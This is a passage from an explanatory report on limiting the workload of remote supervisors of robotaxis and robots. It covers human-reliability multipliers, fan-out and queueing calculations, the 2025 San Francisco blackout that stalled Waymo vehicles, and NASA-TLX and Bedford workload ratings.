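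If the operator must then act under the same conditions, the action adds 0.001 × 2 × 5 = 0.01, for a total of 0.11, compared with 0.011 under normal conditions.

Suppose the operator also has barely enough time to make the diagnosis, which carries a multiplier of 10. The three multipliers together come to 100, and 0.01 × 100 is 1, or certain failure. To stop such products from reaching or passing 1, the manual prescribes a correction when three or more factors are worse than normal. With b as the starting value and m as the combined multiplier, the probability is:

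b × m ÷ (b × (m − 1) + 1) = 1 ÷ 1.99 ≈ 0.50

An invented example shows how such a figure could lead to a workload limit. Suppose a robotaxi fleet meets 50 situations a year in which only a correct diagnosis by the supervisor prevents a crash. With an error probability of 0.01, the company should expect one crash every two years. With 0.10, it should expect five a year. If its safety case allows one crash a year, the error probability must not exceed 0.02, and the company has to keep supervisors out of conditions that push it higher. The multipliers were developed for control-room crews in nuclear plants, so they don't carry over to robotaxis, although the arithmetic does.

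Even for control rooms, the multipliers have a modest basis. Boring and Blackman (2007) traced where they came from in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. The first version of the method, in 1995, had a single factor for complexity, stress and workload. Its multiplier was 5 when the threat was high and time was adequate, 2 when the threat was high and time was plentiful, and 1 when the threat was low. If time was inadequate, analysts were to assume failure.

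The developers took these values from an older method, THERP, in particular its tables on crews facing several alarms. They assumed that in 30 minutes a crew had ample time for up to four alarms, adequate time for up to six, and possibly too little for more. This is close to a limit on task demand, although the developers meant it for choosing a multiplier. Where THERP had no suitable value, they used expert judgement.

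In 1999 the developers split the combined factor into available time, stress and complexity, so workload was no longer a named factor. An analyst who wants to represent a supervisor handling two calls at once now has to describe it as a shortage of time, as stress or as complexity, and the choice affects the result. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not be independent and that their effects may not multiply. Researchers have reported a strong correlation between stress and complexity, so the multipliers of 2 and 5 in the example may partly count the same difficulty twice.

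The NRC has since built a successor. In 2006 its commissioners asked staff to propose either a single human reliability model or guidance on when to use each existing one, and staff chose to develop a single model (NRC, 2021). *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) sets out the version for analysing events at plants, which has 20 factors instead of eight. The factors include staffing, mental fatigue, time pressure and stress, as well as one for multitasking, interruption and distraction, which describes a remote supervisor's work much better than "complexity" does.

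Analysts now also estimate separately the chance that the task will take longer than the time available, and they add the effects of many factors that SPAR-H would multiply. Under a simple additive rule, factors of 2 and 5 would raise the error probability sixfold (1 + 1 + 4), compared with tenfold in SPAR-H. The NRC later paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to evaluate the technical basis for the form of the calculation, so it apparently did not regard the choice as self-evident.

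Analysts using these methods had to estimate how much bad conditions raise the chance of an error, and they judged that the increase could be tenfold or more. Few safety cases have that much margin. But none of these methods can identify the number of requests per hour at which a particular supervisor starts to fail.

### Is workload a real quantity?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic objection in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They argued that terms such as complacency and loss of situation awareness sound scientific but work like everyday explanations, replacing one broad label with another instead of breaking it down into observable processes. Explanations that use these terms are also hard to prove wrong, and people stretch the terms to cover situations far from those in which they arose.

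Explanations based on workload can also be circular. An investigator might decide that a supervisor missed a request because of overload when the only sign of overload is the missed request. The standard definition of overload, as workload so high that performance suffers, makes this mistake easy.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that workload, situation awareness and trust in automation are separate from performance, and that many experiments support these constructs. Two supervisors can perform equally well while one has far less spare capacity, and giving them a second task will reveal the difference. The remedies also differ, since an overloaded supervisor needs fewer tasks, while one who has misunderstood the situation may need a better display.

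The reply succeeds where someone measures workload independently of the failure it is supposed to explain. Wickens's own interference model passes that test because its predictions could turn out wrong, but many accident reports would not. A workload limit does better than those reports because whoever sets it has to name a measure and a value in advance. If supervisors below the limit miss as much as those above it, the limit was wrong.

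Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using experimental data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think such systems differ in kind from simple ones. The 2014 meta-analysis gives their concern some support, since 14 of its 18 experiments used students and only three used experts in realistic simulations. Its results did not differ noticeably between experts and students, but a difference would have been hard to detect with so few expert studies. It is sensible to treat laboratory findings as a reason to suspect a problem, and to look for evidence of it in trials with the company's own supervisors, equipment and requests.

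### Would something else work better?

If the concern is missed events, a company could limit those instead of workload. Supervisors could then handle as much as they liked, provided they kept catching the important cases. This would avoid disputes about how to define workload, and it would expose supervisors who keep their utilisation down by checking less.

The important cases are too rare for a company to measure quickly how often supervisors miss them. To be 95% confident that supervisors miss fewer than one in 100, it needs about 300 cases in a row without a miss. In the invented fleet, with 50 such cases a year, that would take six years, and the staffing would have changed well before then. Some misses also leave no trace, because the vehicle never asked for help. A company can gather evidence faster by planting test cases among the real requests. The results are a good check on whether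 the workload limit is in the right place, but the company still needs the limit so that it can act before anyone misses a real case.

A ceiling can also lead to underload, where supervisors have too little to do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fleet sends 60 requests an hour in the early evening and six an hour at 3 a.m., and the limit is six per supervisor per hour. The company needs ten people in the evening. If all ten stay through the night, each will get only one request every 100 minutes. If nine go home, the remaining supervisor is comfortably occupied but has no help in a surge. Johnsen and Park recommend assessing boredom and the ability to handle surprises during quiet periods, as well as high workload.

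A company could set a minimum workload, but the evidence on complacency is a reason not to meet it with unrelated chores. Extra tasks compete with supervision, and people absorbed in them need time to return their attention to it. The experiments on automation failure suggest that it is better to give supervisors a larger part in the decisions they already oversee. Rotating people between active and standby duty may also help. Drivers in the studies that Vasta and Biondi pooled looked away more without any significant change in workload, so a company also needs some direct evidence of attention.

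The most radical alternative is to remove the need for the supervisor. The hierarchy of controls, safety engineers' standard ranking of remedies, puts eliminating a hazard first and substituting something safer second. Johnsen and Park place workload assessments third, among engineering controls, and procedures and training fourth. A limit that exists only as a staffing rule would presumably rank fourth, with procedures.

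Researchers have given little attention to eliminating the supervisory role. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) surveyed influential studies from several fields and sorted their recommendations into six groups. Fewer than about 5% of the studies suggested avoiding the supervisory role, while around 70% or more suggested supporting the supervisor's thinking or making better use of the surroundings. The survey's question may partly explain this, because researchers who ask how to keep people engaged have usually accepted that the supervisor will stay.

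Where a company can eliminate its reliance on supervisors for safety, that is better than limiting their workload. If a vehicle can always bring itself to a safe stop and will refuse dangerous advice, an overworked supervisor causes delays instead of crashes. But the company has to remove the reliance completely. Automating only the easy interventions leaves the supervisor with the hard ones, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. And if the company's safety case still includes the supervisor catching what the vehicle misses, the company still relies on the supervisor and cannot claim otherwise to justify having no limit.

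### When a limit is warranted

A system needs a workload limit for safety when two conditions hold. The first is that a late or wrong intervention could lead to serious harm that no other safeguard reliably prevents. The second is that workload could realistically reach a level, even if only during surges, at which supervisors perform badly or have not been tested. If the first condition fails, a limit may still be justified by service quality and decent working conditions, but it does not belong in a safety case. If the second fails, the design already keeps workload below that level, so a separate limit is unnecessary.

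A limit can work only if the company also has a measure that changes before supervisors start to miss things, and a way to reduce the demand on them quickly enough once the measure reaches the limit. If safety depends on the supervisor and either of these is missing, the company has to redesign the system so that it doesn't need the supervisor to intervene, or not run it.

A pool of remote supervisors whose answers can send vehicles past school buses could meet all four conditions, because the company can count requests and hold vehicles back. Uber's test vehicle in Tempe met the first condition but probably not the second, at least for overload.

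## Estimating how many systems one person can supervise, in normal hours and in a surge

To limit how many vehicles each person supervises, a company has to know how often a vehicle needs help, how long the help takes, and how long the vehicle can safely wait for it. The simplest estimate uses only the first two and gives the maximum for a day when requests never overlap. In a surge, when many vehicles need help at once for the same reason, one person may be able to serve only an eighth of that maximum.

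### Neglect time and interaction time

The estimate comes from robotics. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by how long its user can ignore it. Its example is a simple robot that drives in the direction the user sets and stops at a tree or rock. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its last instruction, and interaction time is how long the user then takes to get it working again.

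Over one full cycle, the robot occupies its supervisor only for the interaction time. Fan-out, the greatest number of robots one supervisor can serve, is the number of interactions that fit into a cycle:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

In a hypothetical robotaxi fleet, each vehicle drives for 60 minutes, then sends a request that takes 1.5 minutes of a supervisor's time. Fan-out is (60 + 1.5) ÷ 1.5 = 41. The supervisor could handle 41 vehicles only by working without a pause, with each request arriving exactly when the previous one was finished.

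Neglect time and interaction time are harder to measure than they look. A slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also gets less done. Users who distrust a robot step in before they need to, which shortens its neglect time. Interaction time includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and translating the plan into commands. Most of this is mental work that a log of mouse clicks won't record. Olsen and Goodrich expected the effort to grow with the number of robots, and they thought that understanding each new situation was probably the biggest obstacle to a high fan-out, however capable the robots became. An interaction time measured with one vehicle is therefore likely to be too low for a supervisor who has forty.

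Software can choose which robot the supervisor attends to next, but Olsen and Goodrich warned that it may choose badly. A security system that shows a guard whichever camera picks up the most movement will show waving trees throughout a storm.

They also suggested measuring fan-out directly, by giving a person more robots than anyone could handle and counting how many are working at a time. The formula then gives the true interaction time. If a supervisor in the invented fleet can keep only 21 vehicles going, dividing the 60 minutes of neglect time by 20 gives 3 minutes for each interaction, twice what the company's clock recorded. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood used the same approach to calculate interaction effort from measurements of robots' activity. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) applied neglect tolerance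 to whole teams of robots, and treated the user's free time as depending on both the design of the interface and the robots' autonomy.

### Time lost before anyone responds

Fan-out leaves out the time a vehicle spends waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that a drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention. They added both delays to the interaction time:

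fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

To find out how much difference this made, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, while the participants changed the plan when something unexpected happened and answered questions from a simulated commander. Nine participants had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones professionally. After at least 90 minutes of training, each did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and the other with 13.

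The participants worked with one of four displays. The most basic was a table of times and targets, and the next showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline. Another added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. With the most automated display, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed this within 30 seconds.

On average, an interaction took 82 seconds, a drone waited 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds were lost because nobody had noticed a problem. When Cummings and Mitchell added the delays to the formula for the busier sessions, the predicted number of drones per person fell by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others.

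The display that warned of busy periods, which was meant to reduce workload, did particularly badly. Participants became so absorbed in rearranging the schedule to remove predicted peaks that they neglected drones that needed immediate attention, and queues built up.

Only three people used each display, so the percentages are rough. The experiment also always used four drones, so it measured delays and recalculated the ceiling but didn't test whether people failed above it. Robotaxis that request help avoid most of the delay before a supervisor notices a problem, at least for problems they detect, but they can still wait in a queue.

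### Random requests and shared queues

Queues form well before a supervisor is busy all the time, which is one reason to plan for less than the full fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped markedly above 70% utilisation. In the invented fleet, 70% of an hour is 42 minutes, enough for 28 answers of 1.5 minutes each. At about one request per vehicle per hour, the supervisor can supervise 28 vehicles instead of 41.

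Even then, requests sometimes arrive together. If they arrive at random and the answers vary in length, with many short ones and a few long ones, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait. With u as the utilisation:

mean wait = average answer time × u ÷ (1 − u) = 1.5 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 3.5 minutes

The formula assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many vehicles are already waiting. But a stopped vehicle sends no new requests, and allowing for that lowers the average to about 2.3 minutes, which is still a long time to block a lane.

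Sharing the work helps enormously. Suppose ten supervisors answer requests from 280 vehicles in a single queue, with whoever is free taking the next one. Each supervisor still has a utilisation of 70%, but a vehicle now waits only if all ten are busy at once. The Erlang C formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges, gives the chance of that. With c supervisors and enough work to occupy a of them on average, it is:

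chance of waiting = A ÷ (A + B)

A is (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a), and B is the sum of aᵏ ÷ k! for every k from 0 to c − 1. With c = 10 and a = 7, the chance is 22%. The average wait is this chance times the answer time, divided by the number of spare supervisors, which gives 0.22 × 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.11 minutes, or about 7 seconds.

| Supervisors | Vehicles | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 70% | 3.5 minutes |
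| 10 | 280 | 70% | 7 seconds |
| 1 | 36 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 10 | 360 | 90% | 1 minute |

Under a limit on utilisation alone, the first two arrangements would count as equally safe, although their average waits differ by a factor of about 30. Waits are also much shorter in the pool at 90%. This may tempt a company to run a large pool close to capacity, even though supervisors at 90% have only six minutes of each hour free and the formula doesn't account for fatigue or hurried checking.

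The figures also show that Cummings and Mitchell's version of fan-out gives different answers depending on how many vehicles the supervisor had when someone measured the wait. With 28 vehicles, the wait is 3.5 minutes and their formula gives 60 ÷ 5 + 1 = 13 vehicles. With 20 vehicles, the wait is only 1.5 minutes and the formula gives 21. A company should therefore measure the wait with close to the number of vehicles it plans to use.

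### When every vehicle needs help for the same reason

All these calculations treat the vehicles as independent. One vehicle's trouble with a delivery van doesn't affect another vehicle five miles away, so busy and quiet moments even out across the fleet. But a power cut, flood or faulty software update can affect all the vehicles at once.

Suppose a power cut in the same invented fleet makes every vehicle need help after six minutes of driving instead of 60. Fan-out falls from 41 to 5 (6 ÷ 1.5 + 1), but each supervisor still has 28 vehicles. A supervisor working without a break can give 40 answers an hour, so each vehicle gets a turn every 42 minutes. It drives for six of those minutes and stands still for the other 36, including the time taken by the answer. At any moment, about 24 of the 28 vehicles are stationary.

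Pooling no longer helps because every supervisor is always busy. Ten supervisors give 400 answers an hour to 280 vehicles, so each vehicle still gets an answer every 42 minutes.

The queue also builds quickly. If the whole fleet is driving when the power fails, about half of it stops within roughly five minutes. Once the power returns and requests fall to their normal rate, the backlog takes more than an hour to clear, because the supervisors have little spare capacity and the vehicles they release start sending requests again.

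A company could miss all this in its monthly averages. If the surge lasts one hour in a 30-day month, the average number of times a vehicle needs help per hour rises by just over 1%. Even if every request that the ten supervisors answered during that hour had waited 34.5 minutes, the average wait for the month would rise only from about 7 seconds to about 11.

Even the log from the surge understates the need, because each stopped vehicle sends only one request until it gets an answer. While need rose tenfold, the log would show each supervisor's answers rising only 43%, from 28 to 40 an hour. Utilisation can't go above 100%, so it can't show how far demand exceeds capacity either. The age of the oldest unanswered request and the number of vehicles waiting are much better indicators.

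### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a vehicle sometimes requests confirmation from a supervisor and waits for the answer before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and the approach had been effective in smaller outages.

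Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some signals had failed by noon, but the vehicles had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some vehicles back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5.55 p.m. and tried to park its vehicles or return them to depots.

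According to the filing, 829 vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a vehicle unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with the filing. It also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as vehicles.

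The number of stops overstates how many vehicles the dark signals stopped, because it includes vehicles held up by ordinary congestion. Waymo says its vehicles got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Most of these crossings evidently went well, and the company attributes the backlog to the ones where a vehicle needed an answer from a person.

SFCTA says stationary Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes one dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its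 cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

The surge had therefore spread from the vehicles' requests to the phone line the city needed to get the vehicles moved. In its filing, Waymo gave a narrower account of the harm, mentioning two vehicles that first responders moved by hand and declining to speculate about what else the responders experienced. In a separate filing, San Francisco reported three events that directly affected the fire department's response, but conceded that its records could not give a complete picture.

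Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That fits Waymo's timeline, in which the vehicles sent requests for help as designed and the company couldn't answer them quickly enough. But the design generated those requests, and a rule that makes each vehicle request confirmation produces more of them as the fleet grows. Waymo acknowledged after the blackout that it was revising its checks "to match our current scale".

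Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that poor systems at Waymo for sorting and assigning requests could have made delays compound beyond what a shortage of people would explain. Pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, answering the oldest request first may achieve nothing if the vehicle that sent it is stuck behind another, so a supervisor has to free the vehicles in the right order. Waymo has not published enough about its queue for outsiders to tell how much poor queue management added to the delays, if at all.

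Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled vehicles at a regulatory conference on 9 January, citing trade secrets. In its filing three weeks later, Waymo published the number of stops. The regulator had also asked how long the stoppages lasted before Waymo took corrective action. Waymo provided the timeline but no response times, saying only that they were "longer than typical".

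At a hearing of San Francisco's legislature on 2 March, Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had delayed its remote assistance and its answers to the hotline. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives would not say how long stalled vehicles had blocked traffic, how many supervisors the company had for its fleet, or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

Waymo did describe several changes, including an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase and a way to mark a region as having a blackout so that vehicles there send fewer requests. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that vehicles in a region-wide outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. Waymo also introduced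 a system for prioritizing problems and gave its hotline staff more training.

Letting vehicles cross without confirmation avoids the requests that cause the surge, but it removes a human check in the conditions for which Waymo had introduced it. That is reasonable if the checks rarely changed what the vehicles did. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence of this, but Waymo hasn't said how many involved a supervisor, or how often supervisors told a vehicle to wait when it would otherwise have gone.

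The change also covers only one cause. On 4 July 2026, Waymo vehicles in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic again, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). A vehicle with a flat battery needs a recovery crew because remote advice cannot move it.

### Why fleet size is a poor guide to staffing

In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 supervisors for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. That is slightly above the fan-out in the invented example, but fan-out counts only working vehicles, whereas a fleet also includes vehicles that are charging, parked or under repair. Most of the vehicles on the road also need no help at a given moment.

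Waymo's other figures allow a better estimate. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, in which the fleet gives more than 400,000 rides. If the supervisors were busy every minute, they could spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average ride, or about 1.2 minutes at 70% utilisation. These are upper limits, because the supervisors also help vehicles between rides and their real utilisation may be far lower. A more precise estimate would require the number of requests, which Waymo has not disclosed, and the length of each answer.

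In a surge, each supervisor's workload depends on how many vehicles the shared cause affects and how many supervisors can switch to helping them. Suppose all 829 vehicles from the blackout had needed a 1.5-minute answer at the same moment. With 70 people answering, the last vehicle would have waited about 16 minutes. With only 20 available because the rest were serving other cities, it would have waited about an hour. The answer time and staffing here are invented, since Waymo has not said how many people were handling San Francisco's requests that evening.

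Not every supervisor can handle every problem. About half of Waymo's supervisors work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, while the team that responds to collisions and deals with police works only in the United States. When a surge produces that kind of work, fewer than 70 supervisors can handle it.

The ratio will also go out of date. The fleet had reached 4,488 vehicles by November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). With the February staffing, that would be 64 vehicles per supervisor. Whether this would mean more work for each supervisor depends on how far requests per vehicle have fallen. In its January filing, Waymo argued against a required response time for customer support, the staff who talk to passengers, partly because staffing and response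 times may change as fleets grow and vehicles learn to handle more on their own. That argument has some force against a fixed ratio but less against a required response time, which stays meaningful whatever the size of the fleet.

### What intervention rates from Seoul can show

Some operators of smaller machines have been more open. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports figures from Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery platform Baemin. The company has more than 20 pavement robots in Seoul's Gangnam district, which together travel over 7,000 kilometres a month. Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of what they were when the service began in February 2025. One supervisor can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three.

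The headline figure of 99.2% is the share of distance travelled without help, which is a poor substitute for an intervention rate. A robot that needed help for 16 metres of every two-kilometre trip would score 99.2% without completing a single trip unaided. The figure also excludes delays, because a robot covers no distance while it waits at a kerb for an answer.

The fall in interventions is more useful, because it allows a rough check of the fan-out formula. If each robot can now run eight times as long between interventions, and each intervention takes as long as before, a fan-out of two should rise to nine, and a fan-out of three to 17. The company reports more than 20. Shorter interventions may explain some of the difference, but the company also changed the job. Supervisors used to watch every robot continuously, which took up time that the formula counts as free. Now the system gives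 them a specific task when a robot needs help.

More than 20 robots is also roughly the whole fleet, so the claim that one person can oversee that many doesn't show at what number performance would start to suffer. If Woowa Brothers does put just one person on duty, no other supervisor is available to help when two difficult problems occur at once.

Delivery robots may get help on the street as well as remotely. In the Seoul field study *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), two to five robots typically operated at a time while an employee of the robot company watched from a distance. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) likewise found field operators quietly following robots that appeared to be navigating the streets alone. This may not be true of Baemin's robots. But anyone using a published intervention rate to set staffing should ask whether it includes help given on the street, since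 a company that copied the remote staffing without the field staff would be short of people.

### What staffing and design can do about surges

Handling a surge with extra staff alone would be expensive. In the invented fleet, ten supervisors serve 280 vehicles at 70% utilisation on a normal day. To keep utilisation at 70% when every vehicle needs help ten times as often, the company would need 80 supervisors. Few companies would pay another 70 people to sit idle most of the year, and the evidence on underload suggests that they would not be at their best when the surge came. Staff on call are cheaper, but half the fleet could stop before any of them had logged in.

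The company could instead take vehicles off the road. With fan-out down to five, ten supervisors at 70% utilisation can look after only 35 vehicles, so the company would have to withdraw the other 245. Those vehicles must be able to park without asking for help, or withdrawing them will add to the queue. The company would also have to act sooner than Waymo, which suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests began to climb. Most vehicles in the invented fleet would have stopped long before then.

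Reducing the number of requests works best, if the reduction is large enough. If software handles nine in ten of the surge requests, demand returns to normal. If it handles only half, each vehicle drives for 12 minutes between requests, fan-out rises only to nine, and 20 of every 28 vehicles remain stationary. A developer who halves the requests in a test may see little improvement on the street.

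Supervisors can also answer a question once for many vehicles. When hundreds of robotaxis ask about dark traffic signals in the same district, one person with the right authority can decide how all of them should proceed. Waymo's new blackout setting works much like this. But a mistake then affects every vehicle in the district, so the decision deserves more time than the 1.5 minutes an ordinary request might get.

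Finally, the company can make waiting less dangerous. Smith argues that a vehicle awaiting advice should either keep moving safely or reach a safe state, and should not pause in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. If robotaxis pulled over before asking for help, a 36-minute wait would mostly inconvenience passengers. Vehicles can't always do this, especially in the middle of a junction or on a gridlocked street. A power cut can also take down the wireless network they use to ask for help. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications as well as overwhelmed supervisors and recovery crews.

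A company can test its staffing plan by working out, for each cause that could affect many vehicles at once, how many would stop, where, and how long the last one would wait for a supervisor. If that vehicle could block a fire engine for half an hour, the company has too many vehicles on the road for its supervisors, even if they are idle for most of an ordinary day.

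## Measuring a supervisor's workload

Counting requests and timing the answers measures only task demand. Nobody can observe workload directly, so researchers estimate it by asking supervisors to rate it themselves, giving them a second task to see how much capacity they have left, recording signals from their bodies, or looking for signs of strain in the logs. These estimates often disagree, so a company that wants to base a limit on one of them needs to know what that method misses.

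### Scoring the NASA Task Load Index

The best-known rating method is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that researchers at NASA developed in the 1980s. People use it to rate a task they have just done on six scales from 0 to 100. Mental demand covers thinking, deciding and searching; physical demand covers bodily work; and temporal demand is time pressure. Performance is how successful people think they were, effort is how hard they had to work to reach that level of performance, and frustration runs from relaxed to stressed and annoyed. A high number on the performance scale means a poor result, which has confused some people, according to NASA's manual.

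People then see all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. In an invented example, a robotaxi supervisor gives these answers after a busy hour:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
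| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 290 | 15 | 970 |

The weighted score is 970 ÷ 15 = 64.7. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives 290 ÷ 6 = 48.3. Under a limit of 60, the company would have to act on the first score but not on the second, even though the ratings are the same. Nearly half of the gap comes from the zero weight on physical demand, since the other five ratings average 56.

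NASA added the weights because people disagree about what workload is. Some think mainly of time pressure, others of effort or frustration, and the weights were meant to reduce the resulting differences between raters. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues found several faults in the procedure in *Weight watchers* (2021). If people rank the six scales consistently, the top scale wins all five of its comparisons, the next wins four, and so on, so the weights are always 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A supervisor who thinks that two scales matter equally can give them equal weights only by answering other comparisons inconsistently. No scale can count for more than a third of the score, and a scale that matters only slightly less than the others may not count at all.

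Twenty fighter pilots weighted the scales in several ways, and 16 of them then rated a total of 715 simulated missions. The average score was 50.3 with NASA's weights and 43.0 without any. It was 47.0 with weights the pilots set by giving the most important scale 100 points and scoring the importance of the others relative to it. Nobody knows the pilots' true workload, so the experiment can't show which figure is best. But the versions are not interchangeable, even though researchers often justify dropping the weights because weighted and unweighted scores correlate closely. Closely correlated scores can still be seven points apart, which matters if a company has to act at a fixed number.

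Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, call the weighting obsolete. They cite a 1991 analysis by Nygren, which attributed the smaller differences between raters to averaging several scales, not to the weights. People also say they skip the pairwise comparisons to save time, according to *Investigating the Task Load* (2025). The saving may be small, since the whole questionnaire took about 30 seconds in a simulated-flight experiment, *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance, Subjective Workload*. That is less than a second and a half for each of the 21 answers, so people may not compare the pairs carefully.

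The unweighted average is probably good enough for comparing busy and quiet periods in the same job, because physical demand will lower every score by a similar amount when everyone sits at a desk. The company should still keep the six separate ratings, because a score of 50 caused by time pressure needs a different remedy from one caused by frustration with the software.

### What a score of 50 means

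There is no NASA-TLX score at which overload generally begins. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviews studies that used a standard multitasking test, in which people track a target, watch gauges, manage fuel and answer radio calls. Across 19 studies, the average NASA-TLX score was 25.3 for easy versions of the test and 62.8 for hard ones. But scores ranged from 10 to 56 for the easy versions and from 45 to 77 for the hard ones, so a score of 50 could have come from either.

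The bottom of the scale is unclear too, since Babaei and colleagues mention two groups who did nothing but wait and still gave average scores of 12.0 and 14.8. They also describe evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so equal steps on the scale don't represent equal steps in workload, and a score of 80 doesn't mean a third more workload than a score of 60.

Scales also differ in design. In *Tipping the Scales*, Taylor lists the lack of a standard layout and inconsistent rounding among the criticisms of NASA-TLX. A company that copies a workload limit from a published study may therefore be taking it from a different questionnaire than the one it uses.

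### Ratings during the work

A single rating after an hour's work doesn't show how the workload varied. If a supervisor has 50 quiet minutes at a workload of 20 and a ten-minute surge at 95, the average is 32.5, the same as for a steady, comfortable hour. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, explain that people have to combine many memories into one number and that peaks can influence the result disproportionately, so the rating isn't a true average. A high score might mean an hour of hard work or a few bad minutes. According to *Stress and Workload Assessment in Aviation*, the questionnaire's major limitation is that it gives no real-time reading, so it can't immediately show the effect of a short event.

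One remedy is to play the supervisor a recording of the session and pause it after each part for a workload rating. NASA's manual reports that ratings made this way correlated highly with ratings given at the time, in both a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation. The method suits incidents and surges, when asking for a rating would interrupt the work.

Another way to measure workload is with a rating scale short enough to answer during the work. *Inflight Assessment of Workload Using Pilot Ratings and Heart Rate*, by Roscoe, describes one that pilots and researchers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Bedford, England, developed for test flights. The Bedford scale runs from 1 to 10 and begins with up to three yes-or-no questions. If the pilot could not complete the task, the rating is 10. If the pilot completed it but the workload was not tolerable, the rating is 7,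 8 or 9. If the workload was tolerable but should be lower, the rating is 4, 5 or 6, and if it was satisfactory, 1, 2 or 3. Within each group of three, the pilot picks the number whose description best fits the capacity that was left. At 4, for example, the pilot can't easily attend to additional tasks, and at 8 there is almost no spare capacity and the effort is hard to keep up.

The task being rated has to be specific. In Roscoe's example, both pilots and an observer rate a five-minute landing approach at four points, from the start of the descent to slowing down on the runway. For a remote supervisor, the equivalent might be clearing one blocked junction rather than working an evening shift.

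Roscoe warns that the ratings depend on each pilot's experience, so comparing one pilot's 6 with another's is not valid. This is a serious problem for a limit that applies to everyone. He also found the ratings less valuable for pilots who were only monitoring, which is much of what supervisors do. And a rating of 7 could reflect ten seconds of effort or ten minutes.

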